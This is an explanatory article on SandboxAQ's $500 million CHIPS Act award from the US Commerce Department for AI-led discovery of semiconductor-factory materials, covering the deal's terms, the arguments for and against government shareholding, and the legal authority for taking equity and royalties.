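# SandboxAQ's $500 million CHIPS Act award for AI materials discovery

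## The award and its terms

On 17 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced that it had signed an agreement to give SandboxAQ, an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, $500 million to search for new materials for semiconductor factories. In exchange, the department receives a minority stake in the company and will collect royalties if SandboxAQ licenses a successful formula to a manufacturer. Some trade coverage appeared weeks later, including Evertiq's *SandboxAQ wins $500M award to accelerate AI-led materials discovery* (2026) on 10 July.

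The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, or CHIPS Act, which Congress passed to rebuild chip manufacturing in the United States. The act provided $39 billion for manufacturing, mostly as subsidies for fabs (factories that make chips), and $11 billion for research. SandboxAQ's award comes from the research money and amounts to a little under 5 per cent of it.

The CHIPS Research and Development Office (CHIPS R&D Office) awards the research funds. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and takes applications under an open call, Broad Agency Announcement 2025-NIST-CHIPS-CRDO-01. At the end of NIST's official notice of the award, *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*, the office invites further proposals for research, prototypes and commercial products that advance American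 microelectronics, without limiting them to materials or AI.

Other companies had agreed to give up shares for this money before SandboxAQ did. On 21 May 2026 the office announced letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine quantum-computing companies, and NIST made a minority stake in each company a condition of the funds. A letter of intent normally leaves the binding contract for later. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* that five of the nine deals became final awards on 8 September: up to $375 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and up to $100 million each for Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. The department presented the SandboxAQ deal from the start as a definitive agreement, meaning a signed contract, and gave its value as $500 million, not "up to" that sum. Whether the CHIPS Act lets the office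 take shares for research money is an open legal question.

### SandboxAQ before the award

Jack Hidary started SandboxAQ inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2016. Alphabet spun it out in 2022, and Hidary is still its chief executive. The "AQ" in the name stands for AI and quantum technology.

Most of SandboxAQ's earlier business had little to do with chip factories. Nellis, who covered the award for Reuters, mentions biotechnology and quantum navigation sensors, which could replace satellite positioning. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also lists medical diagnostics and AQtive Guard in its profile *How to invest in SandboxAQ stock pre-IPO*. AQtive Guard is a cybersecurity product that helps organisations prepare for quantum computers that could break current encryption. SandboxAQ says the consulting firm Accenture agreed in 2024 to deploy it more widely, in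 industries including financial services and life sciences.

SandboxAQ calls its AI systems "large quantitative models", or LQMs. It trains them on measurements and on physics and chemistry simulations, whereas chatbots learn from text. The company was already interested in chemistry and materials before June 2026. Its researchers published a paper in 2025 on breaking down PFAS, the persistent fluorine chemicals that chip factories use, and another in April 2026 on models for catalysts. Nellis describes materials for chip manufacturing as a new direction for the company.

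Investors valued SandboxAQ at $5.75 billion in April 2025, when it closed a funding round of more than $450 million. Google, the chip designer Nvidia, the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio and the bank BNP Paribas all invested, according to MT Newswires' *Alphabet's Google, Nvidia Invest in Quantum AI Startup SandboxAQ* (2025). Other backers include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Salesforce founder Marc Benioff, funds that T. Rowe Price advises, and IQT, a venture investor that works for US intelligence agencies. By June 2026 the company had raised a little over $1 billion from investors, according to Reuters, roughly twice the value of the federal award.

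SandboxAQ's revenue in early 2025 looked very small for its valuation. According to Forge, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in July 2025 that the company had forecast $90 million of revenue for the year but took in only $10 million in the first quarter. About 90 per cent of that reportedly came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin's foundation. The Information called the company's success up to then "illusory". These figures are second-hand and cover a single quarter more than a year before the award, and Forge also notes later deals with the US Department of War and the government of Bahrain. Still, they suggest that the company had few large paying customers in early 2025, which matters to a shareholder.

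### The four programme areas

According to Nellis, the contract requires SandboxAQ to look for "commercially viable" materials in four areas. NIST and the company list the same four areas but sometimes describe the targets differently.

**PFAS.** Very strong chemical bonds make per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances useful, but also make them persist in the environment. Fabs use them as heat-transfer fluids, lubricants, insulating coatings and surface treatments. For those four uses, NIST wants PFAS-free chemicals that perform as well as the current ones, are not toxic and do not build up in living things. SandboxAQ (2026) stated in its announcement of the deal that no compliant alternatives yet exist at scale, and warned that fabs unable to certify PFAS-free chemicals could face supply disruption and regulatory trouble at the same time. Hidary told Reuters that where a production step cannot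 avoid generating PFAS, the company also hopes to break the chemicals down before they leave the factory. NIST's summary of this area covers only replacements.

**Catalysts.** A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Fabs depend on catalysts before production to help make the very pure precursor gases from which machines deposit films on a wafer, one atomic layer at a time. Afterwards, catalysts help neutralise the hazardous fluorinated gases in the exhaust. NIST is worried less about a raw material than about know-how, since foreign suppliers control catalyst formulations and the associated process designs, and the award is meant to produce American alternatives.

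Strong permanent magnets are used in the machines that print circuits onto wafers, in vacuum pumps, and in the actuators that position wafers precisely. "Everything uses at least one or more permanent magnets," a senior Commerce official told Nellis of chipmaking machines. The usual kind contains neodymium, a rare-earth element, and China makes more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. NIST describes the goal as magnets with no rare earths, made from elements that the United States can source at home. SandboxAQ's goal is looser. It will look for chemistries that "eliminate or sharply reduce" the need for rare earths, which would allow a magnet with half the usual neodymium. The company also wants formulas that existing American production equipment can handle.

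**Batteries.** A power disturbance of a few minutes can shut down a fab's tools and spoil wafers, so fabs keep batteries to smooth out grid power and take over in an outage. Most of these systems rely on lithium, cobalt and other ingredients with heavily concentrated foreign supply chains. NIST asks for "solid state or hybrid" energy storage made from domestically available materials, and SandboxAQ says it will develop chemistries that do not depend on lithium. Unlike the other three areas, this one concerns the fab's power supply more than chipmaking.

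In each area, SandboxAQ is to screen millions of candidates by computer, pick the most promising, have laboratory partners make and test them, and pass the best to American manufacturers for full-scale production.

SandboxAQ said that part of the $500 million will go to its software, as a "foundational investment" in its core LQM platforms, and the rest to the four areas. It also plans to extend ReAQT, the platform on which it simulates materials and trains its models. NIST expects the award to speed up development of the company's platform, but does not describe that as a separate item of spending. How the money is divided affects what the company gains, because a magnet programme yields nothing for SandboxAQ unless it produces a usable magnet, while the company can sell better chemistry software either way.

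### What the government receives

NIST calls the department's stake "minority, non-controlling", while SandboxAQ calls it "minority, non-voting". The descriptions are compatible, but the company's is narrower, because a non-controlling shareholder may still vote. The shares give the government a claim on the company's value, but Hidary confirmed to Nellis that it gets no votes and no board seat. The department therefore cannot use its shares to push SandboxAQ towards magnets and away from, say, drug discovery, and any such influence would have to come from the contract.

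The royalties are less well documented. Neither NIST nor SandboxAQ mentioned them in announcing the award, but the company and a senior department official described them to Nellis. If SandboxAQ develops a successful material, it will license the formula to manufacturers that can make it in bulk, and the department will earn a royalty. Neither the company nor the official is reported to have mentioned a royalty on software that the award helps to improve, so the public may share in software sales only through the value of its stock.

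Much of what an outsider would need in order to judge the bargain remains unpublished:

- **The size of the stake.** Hidary declined to disclose it.
- **The royalty rate**, and with it the basis of the charge (licence fees or sales of the finished material), how long payments last and whether they have a ceiling.
- **The split of the money** between the four areas, and between those areas and the core software.
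- **The milestones.** NIST has given no deadlines, no performance targets for any of the materials and no schedule of payments. It is not clear whether the department can hold money back if an area fails.
- **The partners.** Both announcements refer to "high-performing American manufacturing partners" and name none. The laboratories that will test the candidates are also unnamed.

Forge's *SandboxAQ stock* lists a funding round that may indicate the size of the department's stake. On 21 May 2026, just under four weeks before the award was announced, undisclosed investors bought 12,091,898 new shares at $41.35 each. The round raised exactly $500 million, the same amount as the award. If the department was the buyer, it would own about 3.6 per cent of the company at Forge's estimated valuation of $13.89 billion. DefiLlama's *SandboxAQ*, an entry in a less authoritative financial database, puts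 the same round at a valuation of $9.84 billion, which would make the stake about 5 per cent. But neither database identifies the department as the investor, and the match could be a coincidence.

### Developments since June

By the end of November 2026, neither the department nor SandboxAQ appears to have published a stake, royalty rate, budget or list of milestones, or named a manufacturer.

At the end of June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science* that Google's cloud business would offer SandboxAQ's models for drug discovery, materials science and chipmaking. This gives SandboxAQ a sales channel for its software, but not a manufacturer for magnets or coolants. On 19 August SandboxAQ (2026) made AQCat, its model for screening catalysts, generally available to researchers through Claude, Anthropic's AI system. AQCat is relevant to the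 award because SandboxAQ intends to build its catalyst programme on it, but the release did not include a new catalyst. The company's latest news is less relevant to the award. *SandboxAQ adds shared rooms to workplace AI platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a 24 November update to a product in which office staff and AI agents share conversations and files.

The CHIPS R&D Office has made other awards, including one of up to $38 million to the quantum-computing company Diraq, announced on the same day in November in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

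The Next Web's *The US is paying an AI startup $500M to break China's grip* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that no new magnet or PFAS-free chemical yet existed. SandboxAQ does not appear to have announced one in the five months that followed. Five months is too short for this to count against the programme, particularly as the department has not said when it expects the first result.

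## The arguments for and against the award

SandboxAQ has no new material to show yet, so the argument so far is about whether the government should have made the award. Everyone who has publicly defended the award either made it, received it or owns shares in the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, attacked it directly. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had attacked an earlier set of awards from the same fund, and much of her criticism also applies to this one.

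### The supporters' case

The case for the award starts with the materials needed by the fabs that the CHIPS Act is helping to build. By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Only 11 of those projects produce materials. A fab in the United States still needs coolants, catalysts, magnets and batteries, and could stop working if a foreign government or supplier cut off its supply. SandboxAQ warned that problems with PFAS alone could force newly built American fabs to cut production, in a press release reproduced in full in The Quantum Insider's *SandboxAQ Signs Definitive Agreement with the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2026).

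Supporters see the danger at different points in the supply chain. The senior Commerce official who spoke to Nellis worried that companies that build chipmaking machines might not be able to buy enough magnets to finish them, leaving fabs with nothing to install. Hidary made the broader claim that securing the industry's future "means controlling the materials that drive this vital sector". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expects the award to "reduce our reliance on foreign-controlled materials". NIST, which is part of his department, says AI infrastructure, secure communications and defence systems also depend on the four programme areas.

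The award addresses foreign dependence by funding new materials rather than domestic production of existing ones. SandboxAQ says foreign supply has held back American production in these categories "for decades", so an American producer of the existing material would start far behind its foreign competitors. A magnet without rare earths would avoid that competition. Making the same PFAS chemicals in the United States would secure the supply but leave fabs exposed to any future restriction on their use.

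The case for the award depends heavily on AI shortening the search for new materials, which usually takes a long time. Stefan Leichenauer, SandboxAQ's vice president of engineering, says the most accurate simulations are too slow to cover the range of materials worth considering, while models that learn only from existing data are fast but "break down when applied to materials they have never ...". He thinks the company has solved this problem. Its ReAQT platform runs accurate simulations to produce new data, which the company uses to train faster models. SandboxAQ says this can turn decades of trial and error in the laboratory into a targeted campaign. The Next Web reported a claim of years reduced to weeks, and pointed out that the speed figures for the company's catalyst models come from the company itself.

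Bill Fraunhofer, the department's executive director of semiconductor investment and innovation, gave a further reason for backing the software when he called AI-enabled discovery "a capability that can identify novel chemistries and molecules" for the whole chip industry. If he is right, the government is also paying for a tool that could help with the next shortage, whatever the material, and the award could be worthwhile even if one or two of the four searches fail.

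The last argument for the award is that taxpayers should share in the profits. With an ordinary grant, the public pays for the research and the company keeps the gains. *Trump's Presidential Portfolio Goes Quantum*, a Cato article that rejects the argument, reports that Lutnick has repeatedly asked why taxpayers should only subsidise companies when they could share in the "upside" (DeHaven, 2026). NIST justified the SandboxAQ stake similarly, saying it "enhances the benefit to the U.S. taxpayer". The department had sought a share of profits before it began taking stakes in companies. GAO found that by July 2025 the department had negotiated profit-sharing agreements on 27 of its 40 manufacturing projects, under which companies pay the government if their profits pass a set threshold.

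Supporters conclude that the award gives the country a chance to end four foreign dependencies, and that taxpayers may recover part of the cost. Neither the department nor the company explained in its announcement why private investors would not have paid for the same work. A supporter could answer that investors will spend too little on national security because it benefits everyone, including people who buy nothing from SandboxAQ, and investors cannot charge for that benefit.

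Independent support is hard to find. The investment firm Paladin Capital Group welcomed the award in *Paladin Portfolio Company SandboxAQ Receives $500 Million From U.S. Commerce Department* and predicted that it would strengthen national and economic security, but Paladin is a SandboxAQ shareholder. No materials scientist outside the company and no chip industry association appears to have commented publicly on the award, though they are best placed to judge whether the four targets are sensible.

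### The case against government shareholding

The Cato Institute published an objection to the award the week after the announcement. The institute accepts that SandboxAQ's work could bring wider economic benefits, but disputes that this entitles the government to put $500 million into one private company, own part of it and take a share of its future revenue.

Cato first argues that SandboxAQ did not need the money. The company had already raised funds, and two of its backers, Nvidia and Alphabet, together held more than $175 billion in cash and other funds they could readily invest. Those shareholders can afford to pay for the search for new magnets if it is promising, and if they will not, taxpayers have some reason to be wary too.

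Cato also denies that a profit would justify the deal. It argues that the federal government is not a mutual fund, and that a gain would make no real difference to the public finances, while taxpayers would absorb a loss. The size of the budget supports the point about gains. DeHaven puts the projected federal deficit for 2026 at $2 trillion. If the department's shares were worth $500 million and rose tenfold, selling them all would cover a quarter of one per cent of that year's deficit.

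Cato weighs this small gain against the favouritism, conflicts of interest, political meddling and corruption that it says government ownership causes whether or not the shares rise. DeHaven explained the reasoning in May, when the department announced its deals with quantum-computing companies. Shares in D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion rose by roughly 25 to 33 per cent that day, which he took as a sign that investors now saw them as government favourites. Competitors learn that winning officials' favour matters alongside making a good product. If a favoured company later stumbles, the officials who chose it have a reason to protect it. All this can happen without the government holding a vote or a board seat, so the non-voting terms of the SandboxAQ stake do not answer this objection.

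The worry about conflicts of interest comes from other deals. DeHaven cited a *Financial Times* report that PsiQuantum, one of the quantum companies, had raised money from a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. He added that nobody needs to allege a conspiracy "to see the pattern". Lofgren (2026) was more specific in a March letter to Lutnick, which said that the department's arrangement with USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, created conflicts of interest. The department had required the company to raise private capital before it would complete their agreement, and the fundraising was to be led by Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to control and his sons now control.

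No one appears to have alleged a similar connection in SandboxAQ's case, although one of its investors, Nvidia, is at the centre of a separate dispute. On 2 December, Lofgren asked the Commerce Department's internal watchdog to examine whether Lutnick's ties to Cantor had influenced its enforcement of export controls on Nvidia's chips (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026). Her request is about exports and establishes no wrongdoing, but it illustrates the kind of overlap that worries critics of state shareholding, because the department regulates Nvidia's exports and now owns part of SandboxAQ alongside it.

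Cato argues that the royalties make the deal even more objectionable. SandboxAQ could otherwise spend that money on research or expansion, or use it to reward the investors who risked their own capital. The royalty also gives the government an interest in one company's formula. Cato objects that other companies, which may be working on a better magnet or coolant, will have to compete with "a government-sponsored rival".

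PFAS regulation is one area where such an interest could matter, though Cato does not use the example. The federal government regulates these chemicals, and stricter rules would increase demand for a substitute on which it collects a royalty. So far policy has moved the other way. Nellis noted that in 2025 the Trump administration pushed back some deadlines for monitoring PFAS in drinking water. By the critics' reasoning, people could from now on reasonably ask whether the government's financial interest had influenced a decision on PFAS, in either direction.

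Cato counted SandboxAQ as the administration's 23rd equity deal and believes the real motive is President Trump's wish for an investment portfolio he can control. In late July the CHIPS R&D Office signed letters of intent worth $874 million with seven more companies, again requiring a minority stake from each, according to Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*. She also noted that some Republicans dislike the practice. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who drafted the basis for the CHIPS Act, objected in 2025 when the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

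A milder objection is that companies should have to compete for public funding. Running Interference's *US government distorts quantum market with premature equity stakes*, a newsletter article about the May awards, argued that the government was choosing winners before anyone could know which technology would succeed. The article favoured France's PROQCIMA programme, which has €500 million for quantum computing and began with five companies. They must pass through three stages (proof of concept, maturation and industrialisation), and the state supports fewer of them as results come in. The SandboxAQ award commits a similar sum to one company for work in four fields. It may also have stages, but none have been published.

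### The case for shared research

Lofgren's objection is about how Congress wanted the research money spent. She made it about the nine quantum-computing companies on 22 May 2026, nearly four weeks before the SandboxAQ award, and does not appear to have commented publicly on SandboxAQ since.

In *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use of CHIPS* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), Lofgren argued that Congress had provided the money for "cooperative public-private sector R&D" on semiconductors. She considered it unlawful and unwise to give it to individual companies in return for shares. She added that the public knew nothing about how the department had chosen the companies or what terms it had agreed, and called the awards "backroom deals". She did not question the companies' legitimacy or the need to invest in quantum computing.

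Her complaint that quantum technology falls outside the fund's purpose does not apply to SandboxAQ, whose four programmes are all meant to serve chip factories. The rest of her criticism mostly does apply, because the main terms of the SandboxAQ deal are also unpublished and the award goes to one company that will own and license whatever it finds.

Shared research is an alternative to direct awards. The law calls for a National Semiconductor Technology Center run jointly by government and industry. Under the original plan, which the department cancelled in 2025, paying members could have used common laboratories and equipment, applied for funding and joined research projects. Many companies could have tested new coolants or magnets on the same equipment, and small firms would not have needed to build their own laboratories. GAO notes that when the department asked the industry in 2022 what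 it needed, companies and researchers called for more collaborative research space. They also said that start-ups struggled to raise money for research, which could also support the case for direct awards.

Lofgren had been pressing this point for months. In December 2025, she and Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat on the science committee's research subcommittee, wrote to the administration asking what had happened to money that Congress had set aside for a shared semiconductor manufacturing institute (Lofgren and Stevens, 2025).

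GAO's August report gives this argument some independent support, although it does not assess whether SandboxAQ was a good choice. GAO found that the department had not publicly described how, "if at all", the award fits the four research programmes in the law. The law also requires a committee of at least 12 people from industry, federal laboratories and universities to advise on what the chip industry needs, but the department has let its charter lapse. A working committee could have advised on whether magnets and backup batteries deserved a share of the research budget. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce plans for the technology centre, a chip-packaging programme and the committee.

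Lofgren and Cato both oppose the government's shareholding in SandboxAQ. Lofgren, who called government stakes of this kind "communism, not capitalism", wants the government to spend the $500 million on research that many companies can use. Cato would instead leave the search for new materials to SandboxAQ's private investors.

### The questions in dispute

Four questions divide the two sides, or leave gaps in the case that one of them makes.

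1. **Does the CHIPS Act let the department take shares and royalties in return for research money?** Lofgren says that it does not, and Cato doubts it. If they are right, the deal is open to challenge however useful SandboxAQ's research proves to be.
2. **Does the AI method work?** Neither Cato nor Lofgren has challenged it. The supporters' case needs it to work, however, and most of the public claims about its speed and accuracy come from SandboxAQ.
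3. **Can anyone replace the four materials?** Software can rank candidates quickly, but it cannot guarantee that a magnet without rare earths can be strong enough, or that a fab will accept a new coolant. The answer may well differ from one material to the next.
4. **Is the award good value?** That depends on the unpublished terms, on what SandboxAQ's investors would have paid for anyway, and on what shared laboratories could have done with the same money. Even a rise in the value of the shares would not settle it for Cato, which thinks that the government should not own them at any price.

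## Whether the law allows the government to take shares for research money

The two provisions behind the SandboxAQ award mention neither shares nor royalties. One lists the research that the CHIPS Act's $11 billion should pay for, and the other gives the commerce secretary wide freedom to set the terms of an agreement. Lofgren and Cato think the department has gone beyond what that second provision allows. No court appears to have decided whether they are right.

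### What the statute funds and permits

Section 4656 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code sets out the research. It covers a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a programme on advanced packaging (ways of connecting chips to one another), NIST's own work on measurement and materials, and up to three manufacturing institutes. The centre has the broadest task, "research and prototyping of advanced semiconductor technology". Congress also directed the centre to set up an investment fund, in partnership with the private sector, to support start-ups and their work with universities and established companies. In 2022, when Congress provided the $11 billion, it changed the wording on the fund from "establish" to "establish and capitalize".

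The secretary's powers come from section 4659 of the U.S. Code. Paragraph (a)(1) lets the secretary make contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" on whatever terms the secretary considers appropriate. An other transaction is a negotiated federal agreement outside the standard kinds, so the standard terms for contracts and grants do not apply to it. Paragraph (a)(3) lets the secretary require payments to the department "upon application and as a condition for receiving support". Under subsection (b), any funds from such a payment go back to the account that paid for the award.

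### The funding notice and its April amendment

The CHIPS R&D Office published its funding notice in September 2025. The law firm Covington told prospective applicants that a clause allowing the department to ask for a return departed from earlier CHIPS Act programmes. Under it, applicants "may be required" to hand over equity, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), intellectual property licences, royalties or a share of revenue. The wording lets the office decide case by case. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), the amended version of the notice, cites paragraph (a)(1) as the authority for the agreements but cites no specific provision as authority for the return.

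An applicant first submits a white paper. The office checks that it is eligible and complete, then judges its scientific merit and its potential contribution to national and economic security. If the paper is good enough, the office invites the applicant to submit a "pre-negotiation package" with a detailed technical and cost proposal. It does not read uninvited packages. It evaluates projects on five criteria: security, scientific merit, feasibility, commercial prospects and the applicant's finances. When it decides which packages to take up first, it gives security the most weight, but also considers whether the project duplicates other federal work and whether taxpayers would get a sufficient return. The office and the applicant then negotiate the agreement.

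Projects must have a budget of at least $10 million and normally last five years. If a project has several phases, the office initially funds only the first. Funding for later phases depends on satisfactory performance, continued fit with the office's priorities, and the availability of funds.

On 20 April 2026, about two months before the SandboxAQ award, the office added a second route, the Investment Fund path, which lets it invest in a company instead of paying for a specific research project. An applicant on this path describes its business, owners, finances and foreign connections, and explains how an investment would serve national and economic security. The office promises to check companies as a sophisticated private investor would, and weighs how likely the department is to make a profit. Companies apply under the general notice, and the office decides which path each one takes,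 including those that applied before the amendment.

Neither NIST nor GAO has stated which path SandboxAQ's award took, and no other public account appears to settle it. The announcement describes what looks like a project, with four research programmes, laboratory testing and a route to manufacturing, but the company's plan to spend part of the money on its core software looks more like an investment in the business. The government's stake doesn't show which path was used, because the office can ask for shares on either.

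The answer would affect how much control the department has over the money. The rule on phased payments refers to phases of a project, and a general investment in a company may have none. GAO notes that companies on the Investment Fund path do not have to spend the money on specific research projects. The quantum awards, made under the same notice, show how a phased deal can work. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports, based on company filings with the US securities regulator, that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, while about half the cash depends on milestones. SandboxAQ is privately held, and no comparable filing about its award has been found.

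### Whether Congress authorised shareholding

The Cato Institute believes that the Commerce Department is relying on its general power to enter other transactions and to require payments. It objects that Congress "didn't clearly tell Commerce" that it could become a shareholder or collect royalties. This objection holds only if an agency needs clear permission to do either.

Other laws give that premise some support, because Congress has been explicit when it wanted an agency to own shares. *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, republished by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, gives the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration as examples. The article, by a former assistant secretary of defence, also mentions In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that the CIA started with congressional support and that already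 owns part of SandboxAQ. It calls the administration's reading of the CHIPS Act and similar laws "potentially illegal", but says government stakes could be useful if Congress set rules for them.

Critics can also cite the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. Its *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (September 2025) concluded that the Commerce Department had acted unlawfully in helping to create Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the technology centre. The office said the department could not rely on its power to enter other transactions, which it called "the antithesis of a specific authorization". A critic might argue that a power too general to let the department create a company is also too general to let it buy part of one.

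That goes further than the opinion does. The office applied a 1945 law under which an agency needs specific authorisation to establish or acquire a corporation that will "act as an agency". SandboxAQ sells software and does not carry out the department's duties, and a minority stake without votes gives the department no control over it. The requirement for specific authorisation therefore does not obviously apply. The department could also cite the opinion in its own defence, because the office wrote that the technology centre "functions effectively as an $11 billion investment fund". The Justice Department does not appear to have published an opinion on the equity stakes themselves.

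A court could still require clear authorization from Congress on another ground. The Supreme Court has required it when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, as it did in 2023 when it struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The $500 million award is small by comparison, but a judge who considered all of the administration's equity deals together might still apply the requirement.

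The history of the CHIPS Act is less conclusive than critics suggest. In a May statement, Rep. Zoe Lofgren called the congressional record "quite clear" that Congress did not want the government to take stakes with these funds. LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars who study political economy, points to an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity in return for CHIPS Act money. Congress did not adopt it. But a senator could oppose requiring equity and still be content to let the secretary ask for shares in some cases.

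### The department's best reply

The department could first argue that paragraph (a)(1) lets the secretary choose the terms of an award, and that a transfer of shares is a term. SandboxAQ also agreed to the transfer, under a notice that had warned applicants to expect such a request. Its consent helps answer a complaint that the deal was unfair, but it does not settle whether the department had the power to make the deal, because a company cannot give an agency authority that Congress withheld.

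Paragraph (a)(3) is more specific, and it fits the royalty better than the shares. A royalty is a payment, which the department can return to the research account as subsection (b) requires. Shares produce no funds until the department sells them or receives a dividend. Even the royalty fits imperfectly, because payments "upon application" seems to describe a fee that applicants pay at the start, not income that arrives years later if a magnet sells. The department could reply that an agreement to pay royalties is itself a condition of support, whenever the money arrives. Both readings are possible, and neither GAO nor the Office of Legal Counsel has chosen between them.

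The investment fund is probably the department's best argument for taking shares. Congress called for a fund to support start-ups and help bring chip innovations to market, and told the department to put capital into it. Investment funds usually own parts of the companies they invest in, so it would be odd for Congress to call for one and forbid it to hold shares. Section 4656 may therefore provide the authority that critics cannot find in section 4659.

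But this argument has conditions. The fund is supposed to operate in partnership with the private sector, but GAO found that the department had set it up without consulting or collaborating with private companies. Officials told GAO in May that they planned to involve companies but had no timetable. The fund is also one of the functions of the technology centre, which barely existed when SandboxAQ signed. In April the department had issued a new charter under which it would run the centre itself. By May it had not engaged the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to be involved under the law.

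It is also unclear whether SandboxAQ, a ten-year-old company that investors value in the billions, fits a fund that supports start-ups and collaborations. The law allows for "established companies" that work with start-ups or universities, but the department has not named such a partner in this award.

The choice of path has not been disclosed, and it could decide how well the award stands up in court. If the award came through the Investment Fund path, the department has plausible legal authority to take the shares but has not met all of the requirements that come with it. If it came through the ordinary project path, the department would have to rely mostly on the general wording of section 4659.

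### How the royalty differs from the usual rules on inventions

Cato contrasts the royalty with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which usually governs inventions made with federal research money. Under the act, a company generally keeps ownership of what it invents. The government gets a licence to use the invention for its own purposes without paying again, but takes no cut of commercial sales.

Suppose SandboxAQ finds a good magnet that contains no rare earths. Under the Bayh-Dole rules, it could charge toolmakers for the formula and keep all the revenue, while the government could have the magnet made for its own use without paying for a licence. Under the award, SandboxAQ will still license the formula, but part of the revenue will go to the department. Whether the government also gets a free licence for its own use is one of the unpublished terms.

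Bayh-Dole does not make the royalty unlawful, because the act covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and the department used a different kind of agreement. Cato's comparison is stronger as a criticism of the policy than as a legal argument. A department that wants American manufacturers to adopt a new magnet quickly should prefer a cheap licence, but if its royalty is a share of the licence fees, it will earn more from an expensive one.

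Some duties apply whatever form the agreement takes. Section 4656 requires the department to develop policies under which companies produce federally funded inventions in the United States "to the extent possible", and to keep foreign adversaries from obtaining the intellectual property. Covington says the award terms also restrict a recipient's right to sell or transfer that property. These restrictions may keep SandboxAQ from licensing a formula it owns to the highest bidder.

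### Whether the award is for microelectronics research

Lofgren also objected to the quantum awards on legal grounds, arguing that Congress provided the money for microelectronics research with a focus on semiconductors. SandboxAQ's work serves chip factories more directly than the quantum companies' work does, but some parts fit the statute better than others.

PFAS substitutes and catalysts have the clearest connection to semiconductors because fabs use them in production or in cleaning up after it. A court could readily accept research on them as research on semiconductor technology. On a stricter view, a coolant is only a supply that fabs buy. The statute's references to materials do not fully settle whether such research qualifies, because they mostly concern "characterization", which means measuring a material's properties, not inventing a new material. However, in 2022 Congress added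 "technologies based on organic and inorganic materials" to the priorities of the national microelectronics strategy, and under the law the technology centre's research is meant to follow that strategy.

A magnet is a component of the machines that make chips, so it is one step further from the chips themselves. Batteries are the hardest to defend, because fabs need reliable power but so do hospitals and data centres, and a new battery chemistry is not in itself semiconductor technology. If the test is how closely the research concerns chips, parts of the quantum programme may do better. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with D-Wave* (2026) describes work on semiconductor processes, insulating materials and advanced packaging, and the statute has a separate programme for packaging.

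The software raises a different problem because the funding notice excludes general applications of AI that are "not directly related to advanced microelectronics research and development". The exclusion does not cover a model used to find new coolants for fabs. But SandboxAQ's core platforms are also used for drug discovery, and the company has described part of the award as an investment in them. The department could defend this spending as the cost of building tools for the four programmes, but it would need to show that the programmes use those tools.

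The award fits well within one of the notice's listed areas of interest, the use of AI to help American fabs and secure critical supply chains. But the notice cannot add to the purposes for which Congress provided the money. GAO's August report shows how loosely the notice is now tied to those purposes. The department told GAO that the notice was now its main way of making awards for the technology centre, the packaging programme and a manufacturing institute, but GAO observed that the notice does not call for projects related to any of them. GAO did not, however, rule that the SandboxAQ award was unlawful.

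### The Intel precedent

The department had already turned CHIPS Act money into shares once before it published the funding notice. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the government a 9.9 per cent stake. According to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*, the government exchanged $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, plus $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. The government did not state an explicit legal basis. Lutnick described the plan as converting grants the Biden administration had promised into shares without voting rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025).

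Several lawyers told the *New York Times* early on that the CHIPS Act might not allow such a stake, and Intel itself warned investors about possible litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

On 5 March 2026, the Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and the company's directors in Delaware. It is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Paisner claims that the board broke its duties by approving, in response to "extortionary" threats, an unlawful contract that gave away $11 billion of stock for no meaningful consideration, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability.

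GAO's account of the deal casts doubt on the claim that Intel got nothing. In exchange for the stake, the department dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached and treated all six of Intel's projects as complete, because the company had already spent enough to qualify. Intel could then collect the unpaid part of its $7.865 billion in grants without finishing the projects on schedule. However, the department's stake rose in value from about $8.9 billion at the time of the deal to $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026, which raises the apparent cost to Intel's other shareholders.

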